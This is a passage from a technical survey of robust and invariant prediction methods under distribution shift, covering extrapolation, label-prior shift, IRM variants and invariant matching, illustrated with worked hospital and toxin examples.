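The affine formula of MM-REx and the anchor objective can coincide. Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Worst-risk minimization in generalized structural equation models*, compare an unshifted environment with shifted ones. For one shifted environment, their result is

worst risk = (1 + τ) · R(shifted) − τ · R(unshifted)

The worst case is over all shifts whose mean square in every direction is at most 1 + τ times that of the training shift. In the toxin example, with one hospital at t = 0 and another at t = 1, the risks differ by (1 − b)², so with τ = 4 the formula gives the anchor objective for γ = 5, which is also the MM-REx objective with λₘᵢₙ = −4. This objective is the largest risk among actual distributions, so the negative weight doesn't imply negative probabilities.

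In this model, the risk is a constant term from the noise plus a term proportional to the square of the shift. Subtracting the unshifted risk isolates the second term, which we can then scale up. This requires the noise to have the same distribution in every environment and to be uncorrelated with the shift. With several shifted environments, Kennerberg and Wit use a weighted sum of their risks, which also requires the shifts to be uncorrelated with one another. Otherwise, shifts of +1 and −1 can cancel in the combined shift even though each raises the risk.

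Their model generalizes the one behind anchor regression by letting the coefficients be random. For example, patients may differ in their sensitivity to the toxin, as long as sensitivity has the same distribution at every hospital. The best linear predictor still has an explicit formula, and its estimate converges to the correct value as the samples grow.

### Shifts in directions that training never showed

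We can scale up a shift only if it appears in the training data. Suppose both training hospitals had the same dosing policy, with A = 0. The regression slope is then 2, but the data are compatible with any causal slope, because the hidden trait's effect could account for the difference. If toxicologists know only that the causal slope is between 0 and 3, and the dose may shift by up to 3, then b = 1.5 gives the lowest worst-case risk, 23.75. If we knew that the causal slope was 1, we could guarantee a risk of at most 4.64.

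In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this problem for linear models. They judge a method by its worst-case risk over the possible shifts and all the causal models that fit the training data. They prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal by this measure when test shifts go in directions not seen in training. On gene-expression data, a method that accounted for the uncertainty about the causal model generalized better than existing methods, and the gap widened as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

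The practical gains from anchor regression can also be small. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies it to patient data from several intensive-care databases. The method helped most on the databases that differed most from the training data, as the theory predicts. But the reduction in error was much smaller than the differences in error between databases. For the most unusual database, a model trained on data from fewer than 100 local patients performed as well as anchor regression.

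### Inputs that no environment contains

Now suppose that the doses are uniform on [0, 1] at one hospital and on [0.5, 1.5] at the other, with no hidden cause. Compare two predictors:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + max(0, x − 1.5)²

The functions f and g are identical up to x = 1.5, so they make the same prediction for every training patient. At x = 3, f predicts 3 and g predicts 5.25, a difference of 2.25. If Y = f(X) + noise, g has an excess squared error of about 5.1 at that dose, and f has the same excess error if Y = g(X) + noise.

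Both predictors have the same risk, IRMv1 derivative and residuals at each hospital, so no penalty computed on the training distributions can distinguish them, no matter how many environments with doses in this range we add. A penalty on the size of a network's weights might favor f, but that would reflect a preference for simple functions rather than evidence from the environments.

MM-REx doesn't settle the choice either. With λₘᵢₙ = −1, it can give the second hospital a weight of 2 and the first a weight of −1. The combined density is then −1 between 0 and 0.5, 1 between 0.5 and 1, and 2 between 1 and 1.5. It is zero everywhere else, including at 3, because extrapolating the risks only reweights the training inputs.

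Nonlinear IRM has a similar problem even when the training distributions have unlimited support. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the center of each cluster of spurious features in the training data, then construct a predictor that uses the ERM solution outside the balls and only the stable features within them. With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, no more than about four in a million training examples fall outside. The IRM penalty is proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is tiny. But if a test environment's spurious features are far enough from all the balls, the predictor acts like ERM on nearly every example. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

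### What assumptions about the function add

To predict at x = 3, we have to limit which functions are possible. Suppose the true function equals x on the whole training range, from 0 to 1.5. The table gives its possible values at 3 under different assumptions:

| Assumption about the function | Possible values at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Continuous | Any number |
| Continuous and strictly increasing | Anything above 1.5 |
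| Slope between −2 and 2 | −1.5 to 4.5 |
| Slope between 0 and 2 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Smooth, and a straight line beyond 1.5 | 3 |
| Analytic (equal to a convergent power series around every point) | 3 |

Christiansen and colleagues prove that continuity alone does not guarantee generalization outside the training range. For any predictor and any number c, some model fits the training distribution perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case risk exceed the lowest achievable worst-case risk by at least c. Exact generalization becomes possible if the function class contains no two functions that agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere. Their theorem also requires the data to identify the causal function within the training range, and it restricts how test environments may change the influence of hidden causes.

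A limit K on the slope allows approximate generalization. If the test inputs are at most δ away from the training inputs and the hidden causes no longer influence the inputs, the excess worst-case risk is at most 4δ²K². This bound is useful only close to the training data because it grows with δ². At x = 3 with K = 2, the bound is 36, the square of the width of the range in the third row.

Christiansen and colleagues also propose NILE, a method that extends the fitted curve in a straight line beyond the training range. In the example, it would predict 3, which is correct for f and 2.25 too low for g. Even knowing that the dose has a linear effect may not be enough if we don't know what the new doses will be. Suppose air pollution determines part of the dose, and the new city is more polluted than any in training. Without a limit on how the dose responds to pollution, hidden causes can make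 the error of any predictor other than the causal one arbitrarily large.

*ANGLE* (2026), which predicts angles, takes a more flexible approach and assumes the function is analytic. It relies on the theorem that two analytic functions are the same everywhere on a connected domain if they agree on a suitable training range. This rules out g, whose pieces join at 1.5. But the theorem requires exact values. Adding a certain tenth-degree polynomial to f changes it by at most one ten-millionth between 0 and 1.5, which no realistic amount of data would reveal, but by 2.26 at x = 3.

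Stable extrapolation therefore needs a stronger condition. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies functions that remain smooth when extended to complex numbers, and relates their regularity to how far they can be extrapolated stably. Its error bounds hold for any test distribution on a given set of inputs, so a user needs to know only which inputs may appear at test time, not how often.

### Learning from noise in the inputs

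Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, use noise to learn about unseen inputs. They assume that Y = g(X + η), where the noise η changes the input before the function acts on it, instead of the usual regression model Y = g(X) + η. A patient with a recorded dose of 1.5 may then have absorbed a dose of 2, so we can learn about g(2) from that patient's illness.

If the noise is uniform between −1.5 and 1.5 and g is strictly increasing, the median illness at each recorded dose gives g between 0 and 1.5. Since we then know g for doses up to 1.5, we can use patients with a recorded dose of 0 to find how large the noise can be. We can then use patients with a recorded dose of 1.5 to find g up to 3. The most severe illness among them is 3 if the true function is f and 5.25 if it is g. The two functions now produce different training data, so the earlier impossibility argument no longer applies.

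The method, engression, fits the whole distribution of Y given X, whereas ordinary regression fits only its mean or one quantile and would discard this information. In general, the largest noise value determines how far beyond the training range engression can recover g, so more noise allows longer extrapolation. The guarantee is strongest for the median. For the mean, some uncertainty remains even just outside the range, but less than with ordinary regression. With slopes between 0 and L and the noise above, the uncertainty at a distance of 0.5 is 0.04L for engression and 0.5L for least squares.

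Shen and Meinshausen tested engression on air-quality data. They trained it to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's readings. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range. Networks with the same architecture trained by least squares gave widely different predictions there, depending on their random starting weights.

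If the noise enters after the function, engression loses this advantage. In a quadratic example with only two training doses, Shen and Meinshausen prove that it converges to a straight line, which is a reasonable fallback but misses the curve. Engression also doesn't separate stable features from spurious ones. If the inputs include the blood marker, it extends the marker's relation to illness too, whether or not a new laboratory would change that relation.

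Later work applies the idea to other kinds of unseen input. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses noise in the inputs to predict the effect of combinations of inputs when the training data vary only one input at a time. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) adapts Shen and Meinshausen's measure of uncertainty to text. The adapted measure is how badly a model could perform on text at a given distance from the training distribution, even if the model fits that distribution perfectly.

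We often can't determine from the training data which assumption is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares a sine wave with its ninth-degree polynomial approximation. Between −π and π they differ by at most 0.007, but at 2π they differ by 11.9. If the noise is large enough, no test on the training range can distinguish them, and the modeler's choice of features and model class determines the prediction. For the toxin, choosing between f and g requires toxicological knowledge or data from patients who received higher doses.

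## Labels that cause the features and change in frequency (2022 onward)

Diagnosing a disease from blood tests and scans is an anticausal problem, since the disease causes the results. IRM can fail here when the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. The same test result then implies a different probability of disease at each hospital, even if the disease affects the test in the same way at both.

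### Bayes' rule and the label prior

Let Y be 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others. For a feature with value z, Bayes' rule is

P(Y=1 given z) / P(Y=0 given z) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(z given Y=1) / P(z given Y=0)]

If the disease has the same effect on the feature everywhere, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a feature value in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it, is the same at every hospital. The prior odds depend on how common the disease is. A label-prior shift therefore multiplies the odds of disease given the feature by the same factor for every value of the feature.

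Suppose a blood test Z is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Half of the patients are ill at the first hospital and 40% at the second. After a positive test, the odds of disease are 1 × 4 = 4 at the first hospital and ⅔ × 4 = 2.67 at the second, or probabilities of 0.80 and 0.73.

The example also has a spurious feature S, which is 1 if staff used a portable scanner. The first hospital uses portable scanners for 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the second for 43.75% and 12.5%. A portable scan multiplies the odds of disease by 2.33 at the first hospital and 3.5 at the second, but the second hospital's lower prevalence exactly cancels this difference, so patients with a portable scan have the same odds of disease at both.

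| Quantity | Z, the blood test | S, the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1 given feature = 1) | 0.80 and 0.73 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| P(Y=1 given feature = 0) | 0.20 and 0.14 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| P(Y=1 given feature = 1), equal priors | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.70 and 0.78 |
| P(Y=1 given feature = 0), equal priors | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.39 |
| P(feature = 1) | 0.50 and 0.44 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| P(feature = 1 given Y=1) | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.70 and 0.44 |
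| P(feature = 1 given Y=0) | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.13 |

When the features are tested one at a time, IRM keeps S and rejects Z. Rebalancing the second hospital's data reverses this. If each ill patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and each healthy one a weight of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, the prior for illness is 0.5 in both hospitals, and IRM keeps Z and rejects S.

Giving the model both features doesn't solve the problem. If Z and S are independent given Y, the probability of disease given the pair is also the same at both hospitals. For example, it is 0.90 after a positive test and a portable scan. IRM therefore doesn't penalize the pair, and selects it over S alone because it predicts better. V-REx doesn't penalize it either, since the pair's cross-entropy is 0.45 at both hospitals, so both methods end up at the ERM solution.

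Suppose that a third hospital, where half the patients are ill, uses the portable scanner for 10% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. The model's yes-or-no diagnoses are still right 80% of the time, because it gives the test more weight than the scanner. But its cross-entropy is 0.78, worse than the 0.69 from giving every patient a probability of 50%. A model using only the test would score 0.50. After rebalancing, the probabilities for the pair differ (0.90 and 0.93 in the example above), so IRM rejects the pair and selects the test.

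### Three causal structures

Wang and Veitch study when such failures occur. They assume that some hidden factors affect the features and are associated with the label but do not cause it. One example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand, and possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. The lighting affects the photograph, and it may be associated with the disease if staff leave the light on for patients who see poorly.

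In their model, a hidden confounder creates the association between these factors and the label, and environments differ only in how that confounder is distributed. The goal is a representation Φ(X) that would stay the same if someone changed the lighting and nothing else. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graph fit these assumptions. For each family, their Theorem 10 gives an equality that such a representation must satisfy:

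| Family | How the stable features and Y are related | Example | What stays equal across environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Y causes the stable features | Eye disease and photographs of the retina | P(Φ(X) given Y) |
| Confounded outcome | The stable features cause Y, and so does the confounder | A review's text and whether readers find it helpful | P(Φ(X)) |
| Confounded descendant | The stable features cause Y, and the confounder reaches Y only through them | Medical tests that reflect both causes and effects of a disease | P(Y given Φ(X)) |

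The theorem works in only one direction, so a representation can satisfy the right equality and still depend on the spurious factors. In the hospital example, S satisfied the equality for the confounded-descendant family by coincidence. Enforcing the wrong equality can be worse than enforcing none, because it may rule out the stable features and increase the model's dependence on the spurious ones.

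IRM is a relaxed version of the equality for the confounded-descendant family. In the other two families, typically no representation satisfies IRM. For anticausal problems, even a constant representation fails, because the best prediction without features is the frequency of the disease, which changes between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem in their Gaussian model by fixing the label frequencies. For confounded outcomes, the confounder can change the relation between the features and the label.

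With data augmentation, we can avoid choosing between equalities. If we change the brightness of each photograph in many ways and require the same prediction each time, the model learns to ignore brightness in all three families. Wang and Veitch prove that this gives the ideal predictor if the changes cover every possible value of the spurious factors and never alter the stable features. In practice, we rarely know all the factors, and some changes alter more than intended. For example, changing the colors in a photograph of a bird may make it look like another species.

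### IRM with reweighted labels

For anticausal problems, Wang and Veitch modify IRM by choosing a reference label distribution P₀(Y) and giving each example in environment e the weight P₀(Y)/Pₑ(Y). The risk becomes

reweighted risk in e = Σ_y P₀(y) · Eₑ[loss given Y = y]

If P(Φ(X) given Y) is the same in every environment, then each conditional expectation is too, for any classifier on top of Φ. The environments therefore have the same risk function and optimal classifier. This gives the anticausal half of Theorem 13, that every representation with a stable P(Φ(X) given Y) satisfies the reweighted IRM condition for any choice of P₀. The other half is that in the confounded-descendant family, every representation with a stable P(Y given Φ(X)) satisfies ordinary IRM.

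Wang and Veitch point out that many practitioners already balance their classes before applying IRM, often without documenting it. Balancing changes the causal structure that IRM assumes, though practitioners may think of it as a harmless aid to training.

These weights are easier to compute than those for covariate shift because they require only the label frequencies in the training data. However, they still reduce the effective sample size when one label is rare. If 10% of patients are ill, 1,000 rebalanced examples carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, or about 40 if only 1% are ill.

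### Two bits instead of colored digits

In an appendix, Wang and Veitch test their theory on a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its color. The label, +1 or −1, agrees with the digit bit 75% of the time in every environment. It agrees with the color bit 90%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time in the four training environments, but 10% at test. To create a label-prior shift, they set the share of −1 labels to 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% in training and to 50% at test.

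The model assigns a score to each combination of bits and predicts +1 when the score is positive. The best scores from the digit alone are +1.10 and −1.10.

| Digit bit | Color bit | IRMv1 | Reweighted IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 |

The reweighted method almost ignores color and is right 75% of the time at test. IRMv1 predicts +1 only if both bits are +1, so its test accuracy is 42.5%. Its score when only the color bit is +1 is −0.08. If that score had been slightly above zero, the predictions would have followed color alone and been right 10% of the time. Without the label-prior shift, IRM finds a predictor with optimal accuracy.

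The result is less conclusive about IRMv1 than about IRM. IRM with an unrestricted classifier must reject the digit, because when the digit bit is +1, the label is +1 with probability 0.25 in one training environment and 0.96 in another. But the IRMv1 penalty only measures whether multiplying all the scores by a constant would improve the predictor. The digit-only predictor is right 75% of the time regardless of the label frequencies, and no multiplier would improve it in any environment, so its penalty is exactly zero.

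The predictor in the table has a nonzero penalty, with squared derivatives that sum to about 0.03. Its summed risk is 1.35, compared with 2.25 for the digit-only predictor, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective only if the penalty weight λ is below about 30. With a larger weight and a successful optimizer, IRMv1 would find the digit-only predictor even under this label-prior shift. The published failure shows that a moderate penalty can be too weak, not that the IRMv1 constraint excludes the correct predictor.

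Wang and Veitch then reverse the causal direction so that the digit bit causes the label, with the same 75% agreement. The frequency of the digit bit varies between environments, and the label frequencies still vary too. Ordinary IRMv1 now gives the correct scores of ±1.1, while the reweighted version gives zero for every input.

Rebalancing causes this failure. Before rebalancing, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Afterwards, it agrees 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two, so rebalancing makes a stable relation unstable. When label frequencies differ, we therefore need to know whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label before we can decide whether to rebalance.

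Experiments on Colored MNIST could not have shown the difference between ordinary and reweighted IRM. The dataset's labels are equally common in every environment, so both causal directions fit the data and the two methods accept the same representations.

The same caution applies to successful tests of IRM on anticausal text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* includes a task of telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions, on the assumption that a film's genre influences how people describe it. The training environments contained artificial shortcuts, which the test set reversed. IRM reached 72.8% test accuracy, compared with 14.7% for ERM, when the shortcut was a set of inserted words that depended on the label, and 70.1%, compared with 20.9%, when it was the length of the description. But both genres were equally common in every environment, and the paper warns against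 reading these results as evidence of robustness to a label-prior shift.

### Matching the distribution of features

Domain-adversarial training makes P(Φ(X)) the same in the source and target environments, so it excludes the test Z, which is positive for 50% of patients at one hospital and 44% at the other.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this conflict limits every method of this type. They measure differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions,

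source error + target error ≥ ½ · [d(labels) − d(features)]²

Making the features more alike therefore raises the lower bound on the errors. If the features match perfectly and a method reduces the source error to zero, all of the remaining error must be in the target.

The bound underestimates the minimum total error. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, where 50% of labels are positive in one environment and 90% in the other, the bound gives 0.07, but the true minimum is 0.40.

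The method can also fail when label frequencies are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example with source inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0 and target inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. An input is positive if it lies between −½ and 1½, so one simple rule classifies both environments perfectly. If Φ adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But every value of Φ then has opposite labels in the two environments, so the source and target error rates of any classifier that uses Φ add up to 100%.

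They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images in which the ten digits have different frequencies. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. Experiments with artificially unbalanced datasets gave a similar pattern. These results fit the theory, but the three digit sets also differ in style, so label frequencies may not explain the whole decline in the main experiment.

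Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization under Conditional and Label Shifts via Variational Bayesian Inference*, explain when matching P(Φ(X)) across environments works. If P(Y) and P(Y given Φ(X)) are the same in every environment, it also matches P(Φ(X) given Y), by Bayes' rule. If P(Y) changes, we have to match the features separately for each label.

### Matching within each label and then correcting the prior

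Matching P(Φ(X) given Y) across environments keeps the blood test as a feature and excludes the scanner, however common the disease is. But matching only selects the features, so the final classifier still depends on the label frequencies in the training data.

Suppose we fit a model at a hospital where half the patients are ill and use it at one where 10% are. After a positive test, the model gives a 0.80 probability of illness, but the correct probability is 0.31. Diagnosing illness whenever the test is positive is still right for 80% of patients, but declaring everyone healthy would be right for 90%. To correct the model's probability, we multiply its odds of 4 by the new prior odds of 1/9 and divide by the old prior odds of 1. This gives odds of 0.44, or a probability of 0.31.

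Liu and colleagues build this correction into their model, multiplying each label's predicted probability by the ratio of its frequency in the environment to its average frequency. In this example, their formula gives 0.16 for ill and 0.36 for healthy. These figures don't add up to 1, so we have to divide by their sum, which gives 0.31 for ill. Liu and colleagues omit this step because they assume that P(Φ(X)) matches across environments as well as P(Φ(X) given Y). With two labels, the two assumptions can't both hold for an informative feature if the label frequencies differ.

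The correction also needs the label frequencies at the new hospital, where we may have no labels. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates them from unlabeled data. The method assumes generalized label shift, meaning that P(Φ(X) given Y) is the same in both environments for some representation Φ. Ordinary label-prior shift requires the same of the raw inputs X, which is unrealistic when one environment has drawings and the other has photographs.

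Their estimate compares how often the classifier makes each prediction in the target with how often it would do so at different label frequencies. If the test is positive for 26% of patients at the new hospital and p is the unknown share of ill patients, then

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.26

and p is 0.1. With more labels, this becomes a set of linear equations, one for each possible prediction. Solving it directly is unstable with limited data, so they find the best fit among label frequencies that are not negative. They use the estimate to reweight the source examples, and then match the target's features to the reweighted source instead of the original.

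Under generalized label shift, the source and target errors provably add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any single label in the source. The blood test is wrong for 20% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so its source and target errors are each 20% and add up to the 40% limit. Modified versions of three existing adaptation algorithms each did better than the original, with very large gains where the label frequencies differed most between source and target.

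The accuracy of the estimate depends on which features the classifier uses. Suppose it relies on the scanner, which the first hospital used for 70% of ill patients and 30% of the others. The second hospital uses it for 25% of patients, so solving 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.25 for p, the share who are ill, gives −12.5%. Ruling out negative values changes the estimate to zero, although 40% of the patients are ill. The blood test, which is positive for 44% of all patients at the second hospital, gives the correct estimate.

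Conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), which Chen and Bühlmann proposed in *Domain Adaptation under Structural Causal Models* (2021), addresses this by first using several labeled environments to find a combination of features whose distribution given Y does not change. This combination can stand in for the missing labels in the target. CIRM then subtracts the part of the other features that the combination explains and matches only the remainder between source and target.

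An example shows why the subtraction matters. Let A be Y plus noise, and let B be Y plus noise plus an offset that depends on the hospital. At the new hospital, the average Y is 1 higher and the offset is 2 higher, so the average of A rises by 1 and that of B by 3. Matching the features directly would reject both. But A has the same distribution given Y at every training hospital, so it can serve as the stand-in for Y. The average of B − A rises by 2, which is the change in the offset, so the method can drop B and keep A. Chen and Bühlmann report that CIRM does better than earlier adaptation methods when both the features and the label distribution change. CIRM needs unlabeled data from the target and at least one informative feature that is stable given Y.

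### Comparing average predictions for each label

Huh and Baidya propose a different penalty, called MRI (for "mirror reflected IRM"). IRM compares the average label for each prediction, while MRI compares the average prediction for each label. The full form of MRI requires E[o given Y] to be the same in every environment, where o is the model's output. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only E[oY] to be the same.

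For linear models, this constraint is linear in the weights, so MRI-v1 avoids the extra solutions that can make IRMv1 fail. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all the spurious features if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ in enough directions. But the proof treats the stable features' contribution to E[oY] as constant, so it requires P(Y) to be the same in every environment. They acknowledge that this requirement is stricter than IRM's.

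To see what happens otherwise, code the labels as +1 and −1. Let p be the frequency of +1, and let m₊ and m₋ be the average outputs for the two labels. Then

E[oY] = p·m₊ − (1 − p)·m₋ = p(m₊ + m₋) − m₋

E[oY] changes with p unless m₊ = −m₋. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the output is +1 for a positive result and −1 for a negative one. The average output is 0.8 for ill patients (m₊) and −0.4 for healthy ones (m₋), so E[oY] is 0.60 when half the patients are ill and 0.56 when 40% are. MRI-v1 therefore penalizes the output, even though the test's rate of positive results within each group stays the same.

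Subtracting 0.2 from every output makes the averages 0.6 and −0.6, which removes the penalty, but the constraint then sets the intercept regardless of how well it fits the data. If we code the labels as 1 and 0 instead, E[oY] is p·m₊, which changes with p unless m₊ is zero.

MRI-v1 can also miss a spurious feature. In the original hospital example, an output of ±1 based on the blood test gives E[oY] = 0.6 at both hospitals, and one based on the scanner gives 0.4 at both. Any weighted sum of the two outputs therefore also has the same E[oY] at both hospitals. With these two inputs and no intercept, the penalty is always zero and MRI-v1 becomes ERM. Full MRI would reject the scanner, because the scanner's average output for ill patients falls from 0.40 at the first hospital to −0.125 at the second. Rebalancing would also work, since it changes the scanner's E[oY] at the second hospital to 0.31.

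The experiments in which MRI did well avoided this problem because every environment had the same label frequencies. On Colored MNIST, ERM had a test accuracy of 10%. With an ordinary penalty, IRMv1 reached 23% and MRI-v1 63%, but with the augmented Lagrangian method both reached about 65%. When the task was to classify images by a coarse pattern and ignore a finer one, MRI-v1 with the augmented Lagrangian reached 86%, the same as a model trained without the spurious correlation, while IRMv1 reached 77%.

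### Keeping the unstable features for later

The approaches so far try to remove unstable features, but such features can still be useful once we have a few labels from the new environment. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, learn both kinds at once. Their method, ACTIR, gives environment e the prediction

fₑ(X) = g(X) + Mₑ·h(X)

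The function g should use only stable features, and h only unstable ones. Both functions are shared across environments, while the linear map Mₑ is specific to each. In a new environment, g can make predictions immediately, and a small labeled sample is enough to fit the final linear layer.

To separate the two functions, ACTIR uses a property of their assumed anticausal graph, which is that the stable and unstable features are independent once we know Y. It penalizes departures from a weaker condition:

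E[g(X) · (h(X) − E[h(X) given Y])] = 0

If g(X) and h(X) are independent given Y, they remain independent given Y at any label frequency. A label-prior shift therefore doesn't cause the penalty to reject a stable feature. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Jiang and Veitch do not prove that ACTIR finds the right separation.

The table gives test accuracies before any adaptation. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS contains photographs from four collections. For these two datasets, the figures are averages over the four environments, each used once as the test environment.

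| Dataset | Label frequencies | ERM | IRM | ACTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic bits | Equal | 10.0% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Colored MNIST | Equal | 28.2% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Tumor images from five hospitals | Equal | 70.8% | 71.6% | 77.7% |
| PACS | Equal after resampling | 78.0% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| VLCS | Different | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| Synthetic, independence violated | Equal | 11.6% | 69.6% | 43.5% |

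ACTIR's clearest advantage is in adaptation. On the two synthetic bits, ten labeled examples from the test environment raised its accuracy to 89.3%, close to the 90% achievable with the reversed spurious bit, while IRM stayed at 74.3%. On Colored MNIST, ACTIR reached 85.3% and IRM 60.2%.

The Colored MNIST results depend on unusually helpful tuning data. Jiang and Veitch tuned every method on an environment where the color agrees with the label 20% of the time, close to the 10% in the test environment. In practice, we rarely have labeled data in which the spurious correlation has already reversed.

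In the last row of the table, a stable feature directly affects an unstable one, so the two are no longer independent given Y. ACTIR then does much worse than IRM, even though the label frequencies are equal. The details of the graph must therefore match the method's assumptions, even when the method is designed for anticausal problems.

VLCS is the only dataset here that tests a label-prior shift, and ACTIR's gain on it is small. ACTIR beat ERM by 2.4 and 1.5 points on two of the dataset's four collections and did slightly worse on the other two. MAML, a general method for learning to adapt quickly that makes no causal assumptions, averaged 76.4%, almost the same as ACTIR.

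## A changing relation between causes and label (2022 to 2026)

Suppose the toxin does twice as much harm at one hospital as at another, perhaps because only the first has an antidote. Let X be the dose, measured as a difference from the average dose, and let Y be the illness:

first hospital: Y = X + noise

second hospital: Y = 2X + noise

Most invariance methods exclude this case by assuming that the mean of Y given its causes is the same in every environment.

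### What the penalties do with two slopes

Let X have the same distribution at both hospitals, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise have variance 1. For any representation Φ(X), the mean of Y given Φ(X) is the mean of X given Φ(X) at the first hospital and twice that at the second. These two means are equal only if both are zero. A model that satisfies IRM's constraint must therefore predict zero at every dose.

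IRMv1 has the same solution. For the predictor kX, half of the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes is k(k − 1) at one hospital and k(k − 2) at the other, and only k = 0 makes both zero. But the penalty also has a local minimum at k = 1.25, and training that starts from the ERM solution, 1.5X, can get stuck there. V-REx leaves the ERM solution unchanged because the error of 1.5X is 1.25 at both hospitals. This equality doesn't show that 1.5X is robust, since its error would be 7.25 at a third hospital with a slope of 4.

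If the model also has a blood marker, a strict penalty can select it instead of the constant, as in the earlier example with Y = X² + noise. Suppose the dose and the noise in Y are Gaussian, and Y has variance 2 at the first hospital and 5 at the second. If the marker is Y plus Gaussian noise with the same variance as Y at each hospital, the mean of Y given the marker is half the marker's value at both hospitals, so IRM keeps the marker and drops the dose.

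Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, illustrate the general point with chest X-rays. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the hospital affects the label directly, and in general no representation of the X-ray makes the label independent of the hospital. In Wang and Veitch's confounded-outcome problems, too, no representation generally makes the label independent of the environment.

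### Reading the new slope from an effect of the label

No fixed function of the dose works at every hospital, but one that adapts to the hospital might. It needs information about the local slope, which an effect of Y can provide. Let X₁ be the dose, a the local slope, and X₂ = Y + noise the marker, where the noise has variance 1 at every hospital. The mean of X₂ given X₁ is then aX₁, so a new hospital can estimate a by regressing the marker on the dose, without knowing how ill anyone is.

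Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, turn this into a method for linear models. They look for a relation of this form, which they call the invariant matching property:

best linear prediction of Y = λ · (best linear prediction of one feature from others) + fixed weights · X

Both predictions may change between environments, but λ and the weights must stay the same. In the marker example, the best prediction of Y from both features is ½aX₁ + ½X₂. Since aX₁ is the prediction of the marker from the dose, λ and the fixed weight on X₂ are both ½.

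Their own example has two causes and one effect, and all the independent terms have variance 1:

Y = aX₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + X₁ + noise

The best prediction of Y from all three features is ½(a − 1)X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃, and the best prediction of X₃ from the two causes is (a + 1)X₁ + X₂. Half of the second expression, minus X₁, plus ½X₃, equals the first for every a:

| | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
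| Weight on X₁ when predicting X₃ (needs no labels) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Half of that weight, minus 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight on X₁ in the best prediction of Y | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

If the training environments have a = 1 and a = 2 and the test environment has a = 5, the matched predictor has a mean squared error of 0.5 in the test environment, the lowest possible. Pooled least squares has an error of 2.9.

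One training environment isn't enough to identify the fixed weights, because the prediction of X₃ there is another weighted sum of X₁ and X₂. Du and Xiang prove that two environments are enough if the prediction of X₃ differs between them. In this setting, the method relies on the same differences between environments that make IRM fail.

The method also requires Y to have at least one effect among the features, because otherwise the features at a new hospital are compatible with any slope. If the mechanisms of the features change too, at least one effect of Y must keep its mechanism, and that effect must not be a descendant of another effect whose mechanism changes. If the size of the noise in Y also varies, so does the best balance between causes and effect. In the example, only a weaker relation then holds: the prediction of Y from its causes is still the prediction of X₃ from those causes,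 minus X₁.

Du and Xiang simulated random linear models with nine variables and changed the coefficients of Y far more at test time than in training. None of the three baselines they report allows for such changes, and neither stabilized regression nor anchor regression improved on least squares. The matching method did better than all three. When they gradually changed the one stable effect as well, the median error rose little at first, but the spread of the errors grew rapidly.

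Their test on real data is less decisive. They trained models on five western cities and used them to predict COVID cases in eight American cities and counties. In the four places with fewer cases, the average error was 0.117 for matching and 0.168 for least squares, but without New York County, matching would have had the higher average error. Matching did worse than least squares in Baltimore and Philadelphia. In the four places with more cases, the average error was 0.506 for matching and 0.554 for least squares.

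### Two labels: solving for a probability

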